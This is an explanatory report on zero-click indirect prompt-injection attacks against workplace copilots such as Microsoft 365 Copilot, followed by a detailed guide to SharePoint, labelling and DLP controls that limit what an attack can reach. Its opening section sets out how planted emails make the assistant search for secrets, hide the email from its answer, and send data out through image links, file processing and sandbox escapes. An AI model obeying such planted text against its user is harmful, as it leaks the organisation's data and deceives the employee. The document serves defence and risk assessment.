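# Enterprise controls and deployment decisions for AI copilots after zero-click attacks

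## How zero-click attacks on copilots work and what a customer can change

A copilot is an AI assistant built into an organisation's mail, chat and documents. When an employee asks a question, such as what a supplier agreed to last month, it answers from emails, calendar entries, meeting notes and files that the employee could open themselves. The best known is Microsoft 365 Copilot, called "Copilot" here. Roughly 20 million people and about 90% of the Fortune 500 use it, according to *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Villamil, 2026). Google Workspace, Slack and Salesforce offer similar assistants.

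A large language model writes the copilot's answers. It was trained on a large body of text but does not contain a particular company's files, so the copilot searches the company's tenant (its own area within the shared cloud service), selects passages that seem relevant, and gives them to the model along with the question. This step is called grounding. The retrieval scope is the content a copilot can fetch for a given user, and it normally matches what that user has permission to open. For example, a payroll manager's copilot can quote salaries, but a trainee's should not be able to.

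Some of the content a copilot can read comes from strangers, since anyone can email an employee. Since June 2025, security researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider can plant instructions in a message and have the copilot carry them out against the user's interests. This technique is called indirect prompt injection. A prompt is the text that gives a model its task, and the injection is indirect because the attacker never types into the assistant. Researchers call the attack zero-click when it requires nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant.

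### The four stages of an attack

The attacker first has to get the malicious text to the copilot, which can be as easy as emailing a known address. Microsoft's July 2025 article on its defences against indirect prompt injection lists other routes, including shared documents, web pages and data that tools return to the model. The article adds that the attack needs no special file format and can be carried in a plain text file. A scanner that looks for malicious code in attachments may therefore miss the attack, because it is written in ordinary language. The attacker can also hide the text from human readers while keeping it readable to the model.

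The copilot then has to retrieve the planted message, which sits in the mailbox until the employee asks a question for which the search picks it out. This can happen even if the employee has never opened the message. The attacker cannot choose when it happens, and the attack fails if no question ever matches. But an attacker can make a match more likely. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the researchers behind the first of these attacks did so by writing one email that covered several subjects employees commonly ask about.

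In the third stage, the model follows an instruction in the planted passage. It receives the employee's question and the retrieved passages as one run of text, so it can mistake a sentence in the planted passage for a legitimate instruction. Typically the instruction is to look for something sensitive. Because the copilot works with the user's permissions, the attacker can use them without logging in. In EchoLeak, the attack Willison describes, the planted text also kept Copilot from mentioning the email in its answer, which removed the clue most likely to make an employee suspicious.

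Finally the data has to leave. A model only produces text, so something else must carry that text to the attacker. Any route that does so is an outbound channel. Microsoft's article describes four:

- an image address with the stolen data written into it, which the user's browser contacts automatically in order to display the picture
- a link that works the same way but that the user has to click
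- a tool, such as one that can write to a public website
- a covert channel, in which an outsider can observe whether the assistant used a tool and so learns one bit of information at a time

Images have mattered most in the zero-click cases, because browsers load them unasked.

An attack has to get through all four stages, so reliably blocking any one of them stops the theft. Most of the industry's effort has gone into the third stage, obedience, where nobody has found a dependable defense.

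### Why models obey planted text

Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Willison uses the comparison to explain what goes wrong in a copilot. The model receives all its text joined together and cannot take account of where each part came from when processing it.

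The fix that works for databases does not work for language models. A database accepts commands in a formal grammar, so an engineer can settle in advance which part of a request is the command. A language model has a trained tendency to follow instructions, and wording anywhere in the input can trigger it. Some outside text should also influence the answer. If a client's email asks for a reply by Friday in a certain format, an assistant drafting the reply should take that into account. Microsoft's article notes that people give a model text so that the text can influence the output, and it calls indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of modern language models.

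Developers have tried to add the missing boundary to the input itself. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, marks outside text before the model sees it by putting randomised markers around the text, inserting a special character between its words, or converting it into another encoding. The model also has a standing instruction not to obey text marked this way. Microsoft reports that such measures make injection less likely, but the rule against obeying marked text is itself an instruction, and the model follows it only most of the time.

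A more promising line of work enforces security rules outside the model. FIDES, a Microsoft research design, draws on information-flow control, an older security technique. Conventional software tracks which data came from an untrusted source and blocks actions that the rules forbid once such data is involved. Those actions fail even if the model is completely fooled. However, an assistant under such rules can do less with outside material. In July 2025, Microsoft presented FIDES as groundwork for its next generation of defences. A year later, researchers got three separate zero-click attacks past the defences Copilot had at the time.

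### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

Microsoft's article sorts defences into two kinds. A probabilistic defence lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, while a deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does. Spotlighting is probabilistic, and so is Prompt Shields, Microsoft's classifier that inspects incoming text for signs of injection. Access permissions are deterministic because the copilot cannot fetch a file for a user who isn't allowed to open it, no matter what an email says. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible, but concedes that detecting injections deterministically remains an open research problem.

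The difference matters because attackers can try again. If a classifier has a 99% chance of stopping each planted email, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 100 has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, and the attacker benefits because they can study each failure and adjust. Software now does much of that work. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report on the December 2026 attacks, describes how the researchers used AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and refine the next round.

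Deterministic defences fail differently because each one covers only a defined action, and only if the vendor has built it correctly. Copilot already filtered links and images when Aim Labs, an AI security research team, attacked it in EchoLeak. According to Willison, the filter missed a less common way of writing an address, and the list of approved image sources included a Microsoft service that forwarded requests elsewhere, so loading an image from an approved address could still send data to an unapproved one.

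Microsoft's third safeguard is user approval. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but a person has to approve and send it. The software always enforces this step, though the protection still depends on how closely a busy employee reads the draft.

### What researchers have disclosed since June 2025

Five disclosures about Microsoft's assistants form the core of the public record. Only two of them describe zero-click attacks.

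- EchoLeak, 11 June 2025: zero-click. One email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out company data, in what its discoverers called the first zero-click AI vulnerability, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported.
- SearchLeak, 15 June 2026: one click. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address that made Copilot's enterprise search look through the victim's mail and files and pass on what it found.
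- ChatMate, 6 August 2026: not presented as zero-click, since the user has to ask Copilot about a planted document. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, showed that the attacker could then direct the victim's session, one request after another.
- CoSnitch, 18 August 2026: one click. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) concerns Copilot Personal, the consumer product, and an attack that could read connected accounts such as Gmail.
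- ReLeak, 3 December 2026: zero-click, in three separate chains. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published them for Cato Networks, and Microsoft had patched them between 17 September and 15 November.

The recent ReLeak attack had three chains, which differed only in the last stage, when the data left. Each began with an email that the victim never opened and an ordinary question to Copilot. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes all three. In one, Copilot put confidential data into an image address, and Microsoft's Bing service passed it to the attacker's server. In another, Copilot saved a document with a link containing the data, and Microsoft's background processing of the file contacted the link's address. Antipov reports that in tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened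 the document.

The remaining chain used the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write and run small programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network connection. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that the data went directly to an external server, although Microsoft's documentation ruled out such traffic. A sandbox without a network is a clear example of a deterministic control, yet researchers escaped Copilot's sandbox twice in 2026, in ChatMate and in ReLeak. The route through Bing was similar to one used in SearchLeak, which Microsoft had already fixed when Cato's team reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August.

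Microsoft's products dominate this list, but the weakness is not specific to them. Willison wrote in June 2025 that similar attacks had turned up in a dozen products.

None of these disclosures followed a known theft. According to Antipov, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published ReLeak. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* records no reports of active exploitation of SearchLeak. EchoLeak and ChatMate became known because researchers reported them to Microsoft.

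That is only partly reassuring, because a successful attack would leave little for a customer to notice. In all three ReLeak chains, the final connection to the attacker came from Microsoft's infrastructure, where a company's own firewall can't detect it. Varonis similarly reports that CoSnitch's outgoing requests looked the same as those Copilot makes whenever it summarises a web page. It is fair to conclude that nobody has publicly documented a real theft by these routes, but the number of attempts is unknown.

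The companies behind these discoveries also have a commercial interest in them. Cato Networks sells AI security products and in September 2025 bought Aim Security, the parent of the team that found EchoLeak. Varonis sells data-security software. Rubrik, Lahav's employer, launched tools for governing AI agents the same week it presented ChatMate. The core technical findings are solid, since Microsoft accepted and fixed all of these flaws, but the companies' claims about how invisible such attacks are or how badly customers need new monitoring deserve more caution.

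### Server-side fixes and the next flaw

Microsoft repaired these flaws with server-side fixes, which are changes a vendor makes to its own cloud service that customers don't install and can't delay. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports such a fix for EchoLeak, ThaiCERT reports one for SearchLeak, and Faisal reports one for ReLeak. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports the same for CoSnitch.

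Accounts conflict on when Microsoft patched ChatMate. Villamil, citing Rubrik's head of research, says Microsoft patched it by mid-March 2026. Callahan, writing for Forkast, puts the patch in the June 2026 security updates and locates the flaw in Azure Kubernetes Service, a Microsoft cloud service for running software. Whichever date is right, Microsoft had to make the repair to Copilot's sandbox because it runs the sandbox.

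Customers may have to act when a flaw involves Copilot but lies in another product. In March 2026 Microsoft fixed a zero-click vulnerability in Excel that Copilot made more dangerous. Mishcon de Reya's *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026) lists it in that month's security update bundle. Because Excel also runs on employees' own computers, an organisation has to make sure that updates reach every machine.

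Server-side fixes reach every customer, including the careless ones, but the customer plays no part in them. By the time a company reads about EchoLeak or ReLeak, the flaws it was exposed to without knowing have been fixed, and it has nothing left to do. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, about five months before the public announcement of the fix. CoSnitch took from December 2025 to August 2026. For ReLeak, Cato had made its last report by 20 August, so the flaw in generated files stayed open for at least 83 days after Microsoft learnt of it, and the image flaw for at least 87. Nobody has said how long each flaw had existed before a researcher found it.

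During these windows, a customer's own settings determine how much a thief could take through a flaw that no one has published yet. They cannot improve on Microsoft's repairs to published flaws.

### The three conditions, and which of them a customer can alter

In his account of EchoLeak, Willison writes that data theft becomes possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an outbound channel, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Workplace copilots have all three by design. An attacker needs the untrusted content to give the system instructions, and the outbound channel to get the private data out.

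Access to private data is the condition a customer can control most. The organisation decides who may open which files, and the copilot inherits those permissions. The organisation can also attach sensitivity labels, which are markings such as "Confidential" that software can act on. Microsoft's article describes rules that stop Copilot from summarising files with a given label. These controls are deterministic. But a customer can only reduce the copilot's access to private data, not eliminate it, because a copilot without any could not answer questions about anybody's work.

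Untrusted content is harder to keep out because companies need their inboxes to accept mail from outsiders. Faisal observes that this kind of attack requires only such an inbox, not a careless employee. An administrator can limit what the copilot draws on, but it is difficult to keep outside content separate from internal content. Employees forward messages and paste suppliers' text into internal documents, and they may copy an attacker's planted sentence along with it.

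Customers control only some of the channels through which a copilot can send data out. They can turn off web search or disconnect outside applications, and Varonis advises companies to review which connections they need. The vendor controls how the copilot displays images, processes files in the background and isolates the code sandbox, and ReLeak's three routes for sending data out all ran through those parts of the service. The number of channels also grows without any decision by the customer. Faisal points out that Copilot's abilities to show images, write files and run code each became a way to send data out after Microsoft added them.

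Data theft requires all three conditions, but an injected instruction can do other harm with fewer. Microsoft's example is an assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues, who would see a genuine message from someone they know. In CoSnitch, a web page could write instructions into Copilot Personal's memory that stayed in force in later conversations. Neither attack needs an outbound channel for stolen data, so cutting those channels would not prevent them.

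A customer's expected harm from data theft depends on how often attacks succeed and what data they reach. The success rate depends mostly on the vendor's classifiers and on flaws that may still be undiscovered. The data an attack reaches depends on what the targeted employee can open, which in many organisations is much more than the job requires.

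## Oversharing and limiting which sites a copilot can search

Oversharing means giving people, and therefore their copilots, permission to open more than their work requires. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives a typical case, a site of sensitive HR documents that somebody has shared with the whole company. Before copilots, few employees would have found it, because they would have had to know where it was and navigate to it. A copilot searches everything the user may open, so a trainee who asks about pay can get an answer from a file that she already had permission to open but that nobody meant her to see.

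Oversharing was a problem before copilots. Delve, an earlier Microsoft app that suggested documents to employees, caused the same alarm, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works*. The article attributes the problem to careless permissions, usually set for a whole site at once.

Unlike prompt injection, oversharing doesn't need an attacker. Correcting permissions limits what an attacker can obtain through a planted email, but it doesn't make the model less likely to follow the email's instructions. If exposure is roughly p × V, where p is the chance that an attack succeeds and V is the harm from what it can then reach, the controls in this section reduce V.

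V depends on how valuable the files within the copilot's reach are, rather than how many there are, because an attacker can ask for the most valuable material and one stolen answer holds only so much text. Blocking access to a single folder about a planned acquisition may therefore help a lot, while blocking access to 30,000 canteen menus achieves almost nothing.

### Removing permission and hiding content

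Microsoft 365 keeps shared files in SharePoint, which is divided into sites, typically one for each team, department or project. Each employee's own files are in OneDrive. An administrator can shrink the retrieval scope for these files in two ways. One is to remove an employee's permission to open them, which also stops her copilot from opening them. The other is to hide them from the search that Copilot relies on, though an employee with permission can still open a hidden file if she knows where it is.

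Hiding a site from the copilot's search is quicker than changing the site's permissions and disrupts less work. It also doesn't require deciding who should have access, so Microsoft recommends it as a stopgap while each site's owners sort out permissions.

The two controls work similarly against a planted email. Copilot can't quote a file that its search doesn't return, and because the search service does the filtering, an email can't bypass it by manipulating the model. Both controls are therefore deterministic, if Microsoft has built them correctly. They differ in other situations, because hiding a file from search doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password or a curious colleague who has the file's address.

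### Restricted SharePoint Search

Microsoft's oldest tool for limiting which sites Copilot can search is an allow-list that covers the whole tenant. *Announcing Restricted SharePoint Search* introduced it in March 2024. The restriction is off by default, and the list starts empty. An administrator adds the addresses of up to 100 sites whose permissions she has checked, then turns the restriction on. It takes effect within an hour, according to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*. Copilot and organisation-wide search then draw only on the listed sites and some exceptions, and each user's existing permissions still apply. The restriction also narrows search for employees who don't have Copilot.

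The limit of 100 entries can cover more than 100 sites, because a hub site, which ties related sites together, counts as one entry and brings all its associated sites with it. An administrator who lists a hub is therefore vouching for the permissions on every site attached to it.

The exceptions are wide. Copilot can still use:

- the user's OneDrive files, chats, emails and calendars
- files from SharePoint sites that the user visits often
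- files that someone has shared directly with the user
- files that the user has viewed, edited or created

The last three together can add up to 2,000 items. In Microsoft's example, a marketing specialist asks Copilot about budgets. Before the restriction, Copilot answers from a budgeting site that its owner never secured. Afterwards, it shows him nothing from that site. But if he had recently opened one of the budget files, Copilot could still use that file under the exception for viewed files.

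According to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026), the company stopped allowing new use of this tool on 31 July 2026, and existing restrictions will stop working after 31 January 2027, with no extensions. Microsoft will not convert old lists into settings for the replacement, so if a customer does nothing, hidden content may reappear in Copilot's answers when the restrictions end.

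Topedia's *Restricted SharePoint Search will be retired in SharePoint Online* points out that under the replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, Copilot can search a new site until somebody flags it, whereas the allow-list keeps the site hidden until somebody adds it. A company with 3,000 sites and 100 on its list would have to consider the other 2,900, and every new site, to keep the same protection. The allow-list was crude, and Office 365 for IT Pros called it "horrible but expedient", but it was safer when an administrator overlooked a site, because the site stayed hidden.

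### Restricted Content Discovery

Restricted Content Discovery is a flag that an administrator can turn on in a site's settings. It is off by default. SharePoint's search index works file by file, so turning on the flag means reindexing every file in the site. The files stay in the index because legal searches and other compliance tools need them, but Office 365 for IT Pros explains that Copilot and its agents ignore any file carrying the flag.

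Hiding a site from search and Copilot takes time because the site must be reindexed. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that the change could take over a week for a site with more than 500,000 items, and that flagging many sites at once lengthens the queue. The huge, neglected archives that a company would want to hide first may therefore stay searchable the longest.

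An administrator can't apply the flag to OneDrive. Users can still search from within a flagged site, and Copilot can still summarize a document the user has open. Microsoft also cautions against flagging too many sites, because Copilot gives incomplete or inaccurate answers when it has less content to draw on.

Until mid-2026, Copilot also showed files from a flagged site to any user who had recently viewed, edited or shared them. Microsoft (2026) announced a change on 14 July that removes this exception. It first planned to finish the rollout that month, then moved the date to late September. The change applies automatically to sites that are already flagged and also removes the Copilot buttons from their pages.

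Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* describes the old gap as a corner case and predicts no dramatic effect. That is probably right for accidental disclosure, since the user had already seen the file. It is less convincing for an attack, because the files a person opened this week are the ones she is working on, and an outsider would often value those most. Microsoft's older documentation also exempted files a user owns. The July announcement does not list them separately, although it states that content from flagged sites will no longer surface in Copilot, so an administrator who depends on owned files being excluded should test this.

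Cost is rarely an obstacle for a company that already has Copilot. The flag is part of SharePoint Advanced Management, a set of administrative tools that Microsoft also sells separately. Administrators get most of these tools once their organisation has assigned at least one Copilot licence. Berry (2026) warns in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* that leaving the allow-list may bring new licensing requirements, but Topedia reports that the allow-list itself required a Copilot licence, so most organisations using it should already qualify.

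### Restricted access control

Restricted access control limits who can open a site. An administrator first enables it for the tenant, which can take an hour, and then names up to 10 groups for each protected site. People outside those groups can't open anything on the site, even if they have an old sharing link or were granted permission years ago. Microsoft stresses that group membership alone doesn't grant access, so members also need permission to the content.

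Suppose an HR site is open to all 5,000 employees, but the HR department has 30 people. Restricting access to the HR group blocks the other 4,970 without anyone having to find and delete their existing permissions. SharePoint checks the restriction whenever someone tries to open a file, so it takes effect without waiting for reindexing. Mani (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 Copilot readiness and resiliency with SharePoint and M365 Backup/Archive* that the restriction also applies to Copilot.

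For a long time, people outside the groups could still see some of the locked files listed in search results, though they couldn't open them. A file name alone can reveal, for instance, that a redundancy plan exists. On 15 July, Microsoft (2026) announced an update that also applies the rule to search results in SharePoint and OneDrive, with rollout due by the end of that month.

In Microsoft Teams, private and shared channels keep their files on their own sites. A rule on the main team site doesn't protect those files, so an administrator has to restrict each channel's site separately. Even then, outside participants in a shared channel are exempt. Employees can still share files with people outside the named groups unless an administrator blocks it, although those people won't be able to open the files.

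Licensing requires an eligible Office 365 or Microsoft 365 plan plus either one assigned Copilot licence or the separate SharePoint Advanced Management licence. Restricted access control and Restricted Content Discovery both apply to whole sites, so if a site holds 5,000 routine files and 20 payroll files, somebody has to move the payroll files before an administrator can treat them differently. Satterfield (2025), writing for the research firm Gartner in *How SharePoint Advanced Management Impacts Copilot Governance*, warns that application architects may find the granularity of these tools limiting.

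### Cleaning up the permissions themselves

The site controls buy time, but the grants that caused the oversharing remain underneath. Removing them is slower work, and the order matters.

Microsoft recommends starting with the sharing defaults. One step is to remove "Everyone except external users", a built-in group containing every employee, from the options people see when they share something. EPC Group, a consultancy that sells such clean-ups, warns that if staff keep creating company-wide links while 400 sites are being corrected, new oversharing will keep replacing the old. It also advises giving every temporarily hidden site a named owner and a review date, which is sensible whether or not an organization hires a consultancy.

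The administrator then needs to know who can open what. According to Microsoft, SharePoint's access reports include a ranking of sites by how many people can open them and a list of every site that a named person can reach. The list is more useful for judging an attack because it approximates what an attacker could reach in SharePoint and OneDrive with a planted email, through that person's copilot. Other reports cover the previous 28 days and show where employees have created the most links or shared content with everybody. Microsoft suggests running the permission reports quarterly and the activity reports monthly. Since August 2026, according to Microsoft's *New report on Everyone except external users*, administrators can also list the individual files that company-wide groups can open.

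An administrator can see that 4,000 people have access to a site without knowing whether they should. Microsoft's *Initiate site access reviews for Data access governance reports* describes how to ask the site's owner to check. The owner gets an email linking to the relevant permissions, removes those that aren't needed and marks the review complete. An administrator can start reviews for up to 100 sites at a time from the web page, and for up to 1,000 a month from the main permissions report. These reviews don't cover OneDrive.

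These reviews have some weak points:

- Owners may take the request for phishing. Microsoft lets administrators customise the email partly for this reason.
- The user counts in the report are inflated, since a person who has access both through a group and through a link counts twice.
- Marking a review complete is a separate step from removing access, so the administrator should rerun the report to see whether anything changed.

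A file normally inherits its permissions from the folder or site that contains it. Sharing a single file more widely can break this inheritance and give the file its own permissions, which stay in place when the owner later tightens the site. A site can look well managed while hundreds of its files are open to people who left the project long ago. According to SharePoint Maven, the site permissions report counts the files with unique permissions, which helps the owner decide where to look.

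Grants to "everyone" deserve early attention because a single one can open a site to the entire workforce. Some are by design. *Microsoft 365 Governance in the Age of Copilot & Agents* (Johnson, 2026) explains that when a Microsoft employee marks a workspace as public, all staff can open it and find its content in search. The person who chooses "public" may not realize this.

Links that work for anyone in the company are less of a problem for a copilot than they look. Microsoft (2026), describing how it prepared its own files for Copilot, says such a link gives access only to people who have received it, so the file doesn't turn up in everyone else's searches. Before Microsoft allowed these links, its employees often shared files with large security groups because they couldn't tell who needed access, and every member's Copilot could then find the files. The links are still risky if someone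 pastes one into a widely read document. Microsoft blocks them for its most confidential material and no longer makes them the default.

The last task is to deal with old content. Microsoft requires one of its own employees to confirm every six months that each shared workspace is still needed and that the right people have access. If nobody does, the workspace may be deleted, though Microsoft keeps deleted items in an archive for an extended period. Other customers can have SharePoint detect inactive sites and contact their owners. If the owners don't reply, the customer can archive the content or make it read-only. Only archiving helps with oversharing, because Copilot can still read read-only files, whereas Microsoft says archived sites are invisible to it.

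### What clean-ups have achieved

Hardly anyone has published before-and-after results. The clearest figures come from EPC Group, which reports that at a Fortune 500 healthcare company, the content an average user accessed through Copilot fell 85% in 90 days, from 80 GB to 12 GB. This result comes from one unnamed client of a firm that sells the service, and such firms have little reason to publicise disappointing projects. Gigabytes are also a poor measure of harm, because a few training videos can take up more space than every contract a company has signed.

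Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites research by Concentric AI, a data-security vendor, which classed 16% of the average tenant's business-critical data as overshared. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells both Copilot and the tools for governing it. It tracks its own oversharing over time and looks for sites that expose highly confidential data to more than 5,000 users. It describes these methods in detail but gives no figures for how far oversharing fell.

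A thorough clean-up of overshared content must reduce what an attack can reach, but it is unclear how much a typical company gains or how long the gain lasts.

### A finance user with 40,000 files

A made-up example shows how the controls differ. An accountant can open 40,000 files but needs only 3,000: 500 in her OneDrive and 2,500 on the finance team's site. The finance site also holds 1,500 files from closed years. The other 35,500 files are on sites open to every employee: 6,000 on an HR site that somebody shared by mistake, 24,000 on twenty old project sites, and 5,500 policies and templates on the company intranet. She recently opened 300 of the project files.

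| Control | Files Copilot's search can return | Files she can open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Restricted SharePoint Search, listing the finance site and the intranet | 10,300 | 40,000 |
| Restricted Content Discovery on the HR and project sites, before the mid-2026 change | 10,300 | 40,000 |
| The same, after the change | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Restricted access control on the HR and project sites | 10,000 | 10,000 |
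| Full clean-up, with the closed years' finance files on an archived site | 8,500 | 8,500 |

The table's figures are for an administrator who finds every site. If she overlooks five project sites holding 6,000 files, Copilot can reach 16,000 files under Restricted Content Discovery instead of 10,000, while the allow-list figure stays at 10,300.

Even the full clean-up does not bring the count down to 3,000, but the 5,500 surplus files are intranet pages that every employee is supposed to read. Judging how much the controls help requires weighting files by the harm a leak would do. Suppose leaking the HR files would do 50 units of damage, the finance files 40, the project files 10 and the intranet none. Hiding the HR site would then remove half of the potential damage but only 15% of the files, while hiding all twenty project sites would remove 60% of the files but only a tenth of the damage.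 A company with limited time should therefore start with its most sensitive sites, even if much larger ones are just as badly overshared.

Under every control, Copilot can still reach the accountant's own 3,000 files, which may include bank details and unpublished results. It can also reach her mailbox, which none of these controls covers. If a colleague once emailed her the salary spreadsheet, Copilot can still find it there after the HR site is locked.

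### The executive who needs almost everything

Suppose the company's finance director can open 200,000 files and has a good reason to open 190,000 of them. A perfect permission clean-up would reduce the number of files she can open by only 5%. Restricted access control would hardly affect her, because she belongs in nearly every group an administrator would name.

Restricted Content Discovery helps even when an employee is entitled to read sensitive files, because the flag applies whoever is asking. If the company moves its board papers and acquisition plans to a few separate sites and flags them, a planted email can't make her Copilot search those sites. She and everyone else who works on those documents also lose the ability to search the sites with Copilot, though she can still open a board paper and ask Copilot to summarise it. That restriction seems reasonable for a small set of documents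 that would do great damage if they leaked. If the company flagged most of the sites she uses, it would be paying for an assistant that could search little of what she needs for her job.

An average like EPC Group's can mislead because attackers choose whom to email, and a finance director's address is seldom hard to find or guess. A company could cut its typical employee's access by 85% and leave the person most worth attacking almost as exposed as before. An administrator can check for this by running the per-person access report for senior staff and their assistants before and after a clean-up. The report won't cover their mailboxes, which may well hold copies of the same board papers as attachments.

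## Sensitivity labels and data-loss-prevention rules

A sensitivity label can help with the emailed copies that site controls miss. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* explains that the label stays with a file or email wherever someone saves it, and is stored in clear text in the item's metadata. Each organisation defines its own labels, and an item can have only one.

A label by itself only records that an item is sensitive. An administrator can use it to restrict Copilot in two main ways. The label can encrypt the item without granting the right to copy text from it, or a data-loss-prevention (DLP) rule can make Copilot skip items with that label. Both work on individual items, so they can protect 20 payroll files on a site with 5,000 routine ones without anyone moving them.

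### Encryption and the right to copy

When a label encrypts a file, it also sets what each user may do with it. These usage rights include VIEW, which lets a user read the file, and EXTRACT, which lets them copy text from it. According to Microsoft, Copilot can summarise the file only if the user has both rights. A user with only VIEW also can't use Copilot in the app while the file is open, though Copilot can still mention the file and link to it.

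Encryption alone doesn't keep Copilot out. The default permission level for an encrypting label is Editor, which includes the EXTRACT right. Outlook's "Encrypt-Only" option also grants EXTRACT, while "Do Not Forward" withholds it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises opening a file and checking its rights before telling the legal department that Copilot can't read a library.

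Another exception, which matters more for a targeted attack, is that whoever encrypts an item always keeps the EXTRACT right, so their own Copilot can always quote it. If the finance director writes and encrypts the acquisition plan, withholding EXTRACT from her colleagues stops their copilots from quoting it, but a planted email in her own inbox could still get her Copilot to do so.

Smaller gaps also affect encrypted content. If someone encrypted a document separately from its label, Copilot Chat can return the document's text to a reader who lacks the EXTRACT usage right. Copilot in the Edge browser can use encrypted content from the tab the user has open, unless the organisation also applies DLP in Edge.

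Double Key Encryption is stricter. The customer keeps one of two keys in a service it runs itself, so Microsoft can't decrypt a file on its own. Copilot can't return these files, and users can't use Copilot in an app that has one open. Microsoft intends the method only for an organisation's most sensitive data.

Labels also have an advanced setting that stops Office apps from sending an item's content to Microsoft for analysis. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reports that in October Microsoft extended the setting to every content-analysis feature in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, including for existing labels. But Bertram points out that the content remains available to Copilot Chat and Copilot in Teams. The setting is therefore a weak defence against a planted email, because the victim can trigger the attack by asking Copilot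 Chat an ordinary question.

### Writing a DLP rule for Copilot

Companies mostly use DLP rules to stop employees from sending confidential material outside. The Copilot rule instead restricts which documents Copilot can use inside the company. It doesn't change who may open a file, so an employee can still read a document that Copilot has to skip.

An administrator writes the rule in Purview, Microsoft's set of data-protection tools. She creates a policy for the Copilot location, which covers nothing else, and then makes four choices:

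- **Condition:** the file or email carries one of the labels she names.
- **Action:** prevent Copilot from processing the content.
- **Scope:** the users to whom the rule applies. Since November 2026 she can limit it to a region or department and let administrators there manage it, according to Information security and compliance's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026).
- **Mode:** simulation, which lets her review what the rule would catch, or enforcement. A rule left in simulation blocks nothing.

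The organisation also needs a licence that includes the rule. Bertram lists Microsoft 365 E5, Microsoft's premium plan, as one, and says a company on the cheaper E3 plan needs an add-on to use it, even if it pays for Copilot.

Protection may not start as soon as an administrator saves her settings. Microsoft says to allow up to 24 hours for newly published labels to reach everyone. In a tutorial on the DLP rule, Bertram records Copilot's answer to a question before the policy exists, then asks the same question after enforcement. An administrator can also repeat the question until the answer changes to see when the rule has taken effect.

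Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) describes a small test of a data-loss-prevention rule. Its author created three documents about cryptocurrency rules in Iceland, each mentioning an invented regulation, and Copilot found all three. After he gave two of them a sensitivity label covered by the data-loss-prevention rule, Copilot found only one.

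In that early version, Copilot left out blocked files without telling the user. It now says that it has left out some relevant content because of the organisation's policy. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) describes a change that lets administrators choose where the link in this message leads, such as a page explaining the company's rules. Without the message, an employee may mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. However, according to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot can still link to a blocked item, so employees should keep secrets out of file names.

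Microsoft also offers DLP rules that check what the user types. Microsoft says Copilot refuses to process any prompt that contains a sensitive information type, which is a pattern such as a credit card number or a term the organization has defined. This stops an employee from pasting in a customer's card number. It does little against a planted email, because the employee's question is harmless and the malicious instruction arrives in the retrieved text. Related rules limit web searches. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview of a rule that limits the use of external emails.

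### Which items and assistants the rule covers

Microsoft (2024) announced the label rule for files on 19 November 2024, and it became generally available in June 2025. That same month, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would extend the rule to email, with general release planned for August. Existing rules would cover email automatically, but only messages sent on or after 1 January 2025. The rule therefore does not stop Copilot from using a labelled email from 2023 about an acquisition or a lawsuit. If an executive has ten years of mail, the rule may leave most of it uncovered.

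In February 2026 Microsoft announced that it would further extend the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored. According to *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), Microsoft planned to begin the rollout in mid-April, and it changed the timetable again in June. By November the rule also applied to Cowork, a Microsoft assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

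Microsoft's documentation lists several places where the rule or the label has no effect:

- **Channel Agent**, an assistant for Teams channels, can summarise labelled files even if a DLP rule covers them. It also checks EXTRACT only for the person asking, so others in the channel may see text from files they can't open.
- **Teams chats and meetings** can have labels, but Copilot doesn't recognise them, except on calendar items such as meeting invitations.
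- **Sites and teams** can have labels too, but the files inside don't inherit them.
- **Other organisations' labels** mean nothing to a customer's Copilot, so a supplier's "Confidential" contract needs a label from the customer.
- **Outside data sources** connected to Copilot Chat may have their own labels and encryption, which it doesn't recognise. An administrator can disconnect the source.

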